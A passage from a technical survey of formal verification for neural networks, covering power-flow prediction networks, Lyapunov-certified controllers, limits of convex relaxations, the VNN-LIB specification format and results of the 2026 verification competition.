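This is linear in r, so existing verifiers could check it. It removes the need for a formula for wheels, but CLIP's representation of a wheel and the linear map are both approximate. A proof would inherit the errors of both, and it would still need an input set. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) propose wider uses of such models in checking safety-critical systems.

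When a conventional algorithm already does a network's job, it can be a better source of specifications than another network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from such algorithms for networks used in computer systems. Unlike activation patterns, these specifications apply to any network that does the same job, and an expert can read them and judge whether they make sense.

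## Power grids and controllers: what current verifiers can state and prove

Grid operators use conventional algorithms to solve a problem called alternating current (AC) optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand and keeps every voltage, power line and generator within its limits. The AC equations make the problem nonlinear and slow to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand. The networks are much faster, but although they learn from solutions that respect the limits, nothing guarantees that their own predictions will. Engineers already have the limits as formulas, which can serve as the specification for verification.

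### Making the specification part of the network

The annual verification competition includes a benchmark on this problem, called ML4ACOPF. Ladner and colleagues describe its network as having two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts a solution from the demand. The second is a fixed calculation of how far that solution breaks each limit. For example, it can compute the power on a line, which depends roughly on the sine of the angle between the voltages at its two ends, and subtract the line's limit. A verifier then only has to prove that this output stays below a tolerance, which is a linear specification. Other outputs measure whether power balances at each point of the grid and whether generators and voltages stay within their bounds.

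The proposers chose this design because the competition's file format could not express sines. The design also avoids the manual work of Qin and colleagues, who built a separate relaxation for each kind of nonlinear specification, such as the pendulum's energy. Once the specification is part of the network, a verifier needs only one rule for each basic operation, such as a sine, square or product, and can reuse those rules for every property built from these operations.

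These rules can be loose, and splitting is harder than it is for ReLUs. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so splitting it there makes it exact. A sine stays curved after any split, so the verifier has to choose a good place to split and may have to split again. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose these splits with GenBaB, a method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Before verification, GenBaB goes through many possible ranges for each nonlinear function and stores in a table the split that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower straight-line bounds. During verification, it estimates which neuron's split would improve the final bound most, then looks up where to split that neuron.

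The 2023 version of the benchmark had 23 problems. An attack found a violation in one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without any splitting, the same verifier proved 16. When it split only the ReLUs, using the same method to choose neurons, it proved 21, so splitting the sines and products added one proof. Splitting functions other than ReLUs helps far more in networks without ReLUs. On a CIFAR-10 network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100 difficult images.

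The power-flow results are better evidence about the verifier than about the networks. The proposers adjusted the tolerances and the size of the demand changes until a simple attack no longer found violations easily. The tolerances therefore reflect what the networks can achieve, and a real grid might need stricter ones. Each input set also covers only a region around one pattern of demand. The 2026 benchmark has 69 problems on nine networks with up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, and allows an average of ten minutes per problem.

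### Limits over the full range of demand

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verify limits over every pattern of demand in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Their largest test grid has 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Earlier, *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) relaxed the ReLUs and the quadratic power equations together in a semidefinite program, and *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) applied α,β-CROWN to DC power flow, a simpler version of the problem.

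The properties a verifier can prove depend on what the network predicts. If the network predicts only the generators' settings, a separate solver has to compute the remaining voltages and flows, and verifiers can't propagate bounds through its iterations. Giraud and colleagues therefore also train networks that predict the voltage at every bus, as a pair of numbers. Fixed formulas then give everything else. Currents are weighted sums of voltages, and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. The McCormick inequalities can bound these products.

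One verified training method for power grids includes in its loss a bound on the average worst violation across the grid. To bound the size of a voltage (a, b) quickly, the method encloses √(a² + b²) between simpler expressions. If M is the larger of |a| and |b| and m is the smaller, the size is at most M + 0.414m and at least the larger of M and 0.707(M + m). For a = 3 and b = 4, the true size is 5 and the bounds are 4.95 and 5.24.

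After training, they run α,β-CROWN on the original equations. It can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so they repeat the check with different thresholds to narrow down the worst violation. They allow 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. The table shows violations of the generators' power limits for the networks that predict voltages, in multiples of a reference power (usually 100 megawatts):

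| Buses | Worst found in 5,000 test cases, verified training | Proven upper bound, verified training | Proven upper bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 68.89 |
| 118 | 1.48 | 2.32 | 70.98 |
| 300 | 3.70 | 17.20 | 171.85 |
| 793 | 0.76 | 4.66 | 3,820 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operating limits for large grids, but they use "verification" to mean computing a bound on the worst violation, not proving that the limits hold. The test cases already contain violations, and the true worst violation lies between the values in the second and third columns. The bounds after ordinary training are too loose to be useful.

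Generator violations are the easiest to fix because a program can cap the generators' settings before using them. Voltages and line flows follow from the physics of the grid, so a program can't cap them directly. On the 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that no line exceeds its limit. On the 793-bus grid, verified training reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35, on a scale where a normal voltage is about 1. A violation of 0.35 would still be large, and they acknowledge that the bound might have to fall further before wide use.

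Part of the problem is that on some lines, a small voltage error produces a much larger error in current. In one example from the paper, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. Restricting demand to a narrower range doesn't help enough, since the bounds for these networks stay well above zero even for very small ranges.

The proofs also omit one of the four properties in the competition's benchmark, the balance of power at each bus. A network that predicted the same voltage everywhere would not overload any line, because current flows only between different voltages, but it would deliver no power. On the 793-bus grid, verified training made the balance worse. The average agreement between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power, which does useful work, and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power, which flows back and forth.

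These networks are 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver. The networks that predict only generator settings are just 40 to 140 times faster because they still need the separate solver, but that solver guarantees that power balances. An operator must therefore choose between a faster answer with bounds on every line and a slower one that always balances.

### Controllers with a Lyapunov function

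A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. To prove that a controlled system settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, the generalized energy mentioned in the section on the pendulum. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) < V(x) for every state x in the region, except the target.

Suppose the state is a single number x that grows by half at each step unless a controller pushes it back, and the controller can push by at most 1:

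next x = 1.5x − clip(x).

Here clip(x) limits x to the range from −1 to 1. A small ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. Let V(x) = x². From x = 1.8 the state moves to 1.7, so V falls. From x = 2 it stays at 2, and from x = 2.2 it moves to 2.3. V falls for every nonzero x between −2 and 2, so the set where V is below 4 is a region of attraction. A system that starts there never leaves, because V would have to rise, and its state converges to zero.

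This kind of proof covers all future time, unlike the single-step proofs for the learned pendulum. An ordinary verifier can check it if one combines the controller, a model of the system's motion and V into one network. The competition benchmark LSNC-ReLU does this for a quadrotor drone in two dimensions, with six state variables. The network has only 275 parameters, and tools get about 27 seconds for each of the 80 problems.

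Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' account of how they simplified the problem. One of two simplifications replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate its motion, whereas 2024 work on the same problem used general nonlinear equations. A proof therefore covers the network's approximation of the drone, and engineers would have to bound the approximation error separately.

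Second, each problem covers only a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Each ring excludes the target, where V is zero and a verifier would have no margin for error, as with monotonicity at the nominal input. Proving that the drone settles would require rings that cover the whole region and a separate argument for states close to the target.

Another benchmark, cersyve, does cover a whole state space within fixed bounds. Its control tasks have two to six state variables and use safety certificates similar to the barrier certificates for road traffic. A verifier has to prove that every state the certificate accepts is safe and that no step leads out of the accepted states.

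Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 12 problems in 2026, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The even split is probably because the benchmark includes two versions of each certificate, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses attacks and linear relaxations but never splits a problem into smaller ones. It found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other six problems, even though these networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

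### The convex relaxation barrier

Relaxations can fail on small networks because there is a limit to how tight they can be. The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's input and output, so tightening it requires more information. In 2019, Salman and colleagues named this limit the "convex relaxation barrier". According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), Salman and colleagues showed that the barrier applied to every fast bound-propagation method of the time, and found in experiments that it could severely limit what these methods prove.

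Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle uses only the range of the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and they also use the range of each number in the sum. The earlier example max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1], shows how this helps. The triangle gave an upper bound of 1.5. If a is the ReLU's output, the tighter relaxation adds two inequalities:

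a ≤ x₁ and a ≤ 1 − x₂.

The second gives x₂ + a ≤ 1, and 1 is the true maximum. This doesn't contradict Baader and colleagues' theorem about max, which applies only to the triangle.

A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many of these inequalities, but a verifier can add them as needed, because finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In experiments, even the faster of two methods based on this idea proved robustness for more images than the best possible method that uses only triangles.

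Relaxing one neuron at a time still misses relations between neurons. Let

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The value of a₁ + a₂ − x₁ never exceeds 1. But at x₁ = x₂ = 0, even the tightest single-neuron relaxations allow a₁ and a₂ to both be 1, when both are actually 0, so the bound is 2. The joint inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 restores the exact answer. Such multi-neuron constraints take more time, since a verifier has to choose which neurons to group and work out the constraints for each group. As Mao and colleagues found, even these constraints aren't always exact.

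Splitting can remove the remaining looseness, but it may create many subproblems. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems for α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The bound usually keeps improving as the verifier splits one neuron after another, so Ren and colleagues split several neurons at once and then narrow down the point at which the proof first succeeds. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% but did not change the exponential worst case.

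Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make it easy. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness problems on six such networks, with 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14.3% of the problems for one network. Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* divides a network's weights between two graphics cards, which lowers peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But when the verifier splits a problem into subproblems, most of the memory goes to the slopes it optimizes for each neuron, so dividing the weights only partly relieves the memory limit.

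### What the standard format can express

A file in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, names the input and output variables and lists the conditions that a counterexample to the property would have to meet. For the claim y ≤ 1.5 about the absolute-value network, the conditions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. If a verifier proves that no input meets them, the property holds.

*The CAISAR Platform* explains that VNN-LIB was originally designed for local robustness. Version 1.0 essentially allows only a range for each input and output and comparisons between outputs, as a formula in the paper shows. The format also covers only one network, applied once. Anyone who wants to verify a richer property has to build it into the network, as the power-flow researchers did. Another example is LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on Katz and colleagues' runway controller, in which the steering command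 must stay close to a linear function of the aircraft's position and heading. This property compares an output with inputs, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output.

CAISAR automates this kind of editing. A user states the property in a higher-level language, and CAISAR adds the necessary operations to the network and passes the result to one of nine verifiers. One example property requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for every input of five values between 0 and 1. This property could be used to check whether a smaller network can safely replace a larger one.

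It can also include steps that happen before the network runs. Developers often rescale inputs, so an age of 40 might enter the network as 0.4. A specification written in years is then wrong unless somebody rescales it the same way, and VNN-LIB 1.0 does not record this step.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. Users can now state monotonicity over all pairs of inputs directly, by describing a counterexample with x ≤ x′ and f(x) > f(x′). Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions of the format. Four of the six benchmarks in the second track came only in the new version, including one named for monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks.

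α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six. But the scores are relative to the best tool, so they do not reveal how many of the problems it solved. A better format also doesn't make a property easier to prove, since the looseness of the relaxations stays the same.

### How much of the competition tests robustness?

*The CAISAR Platform* argues that the field remains centered on robustness, even though researchers have proposed many other properties. The competition is a good place to check this, since anyone can propose a benchmark and the participants vote on which to include. It has also grown, from 8 teams in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, to 11 in 2026. The proposers' descriptions allow a rough count for the 2026 main track:

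| What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a label or detection survives changes to the input | 12 | 2,347 |
| Another property of a network with a practical use | 8 | 684 |
| Artificial problems, mostly for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 |
| No description available | 1 | 150 |

A third of the benchmarks and a fifth of the problems therefore test something other than robustness in a practical network. This supports CAISAR's argument, although the share is not negligible. Some cases are debatable. The first group includes changes that are not small boxes around an image, such as sheared digits from a generative model, and one benchmark that reuses a few ACAS Xu problems. The second group includes a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, which mixes robustness with monotonicity. The benchmarks in the second track have no descriptions, but several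 of their names suggest properties other than robustness.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. No incorrect results were recorded for Vibecheck, but 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. For α,β-CROWN this happened once, and for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times.

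A verifier can be sound in theory and still have bugs. The competition already requires tools to supply counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

A network can violate a property that has been proved for it, because most verifiers treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, while computers round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). SoftSign always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A network that uses SoftSign could therefore be proved monotonic in exact arithmetic and still violate monotonicity slightly when it runs.

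Tools that analyze the program code directly take this rounding into account, but they perform much worse. The paper tested eight of them on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.
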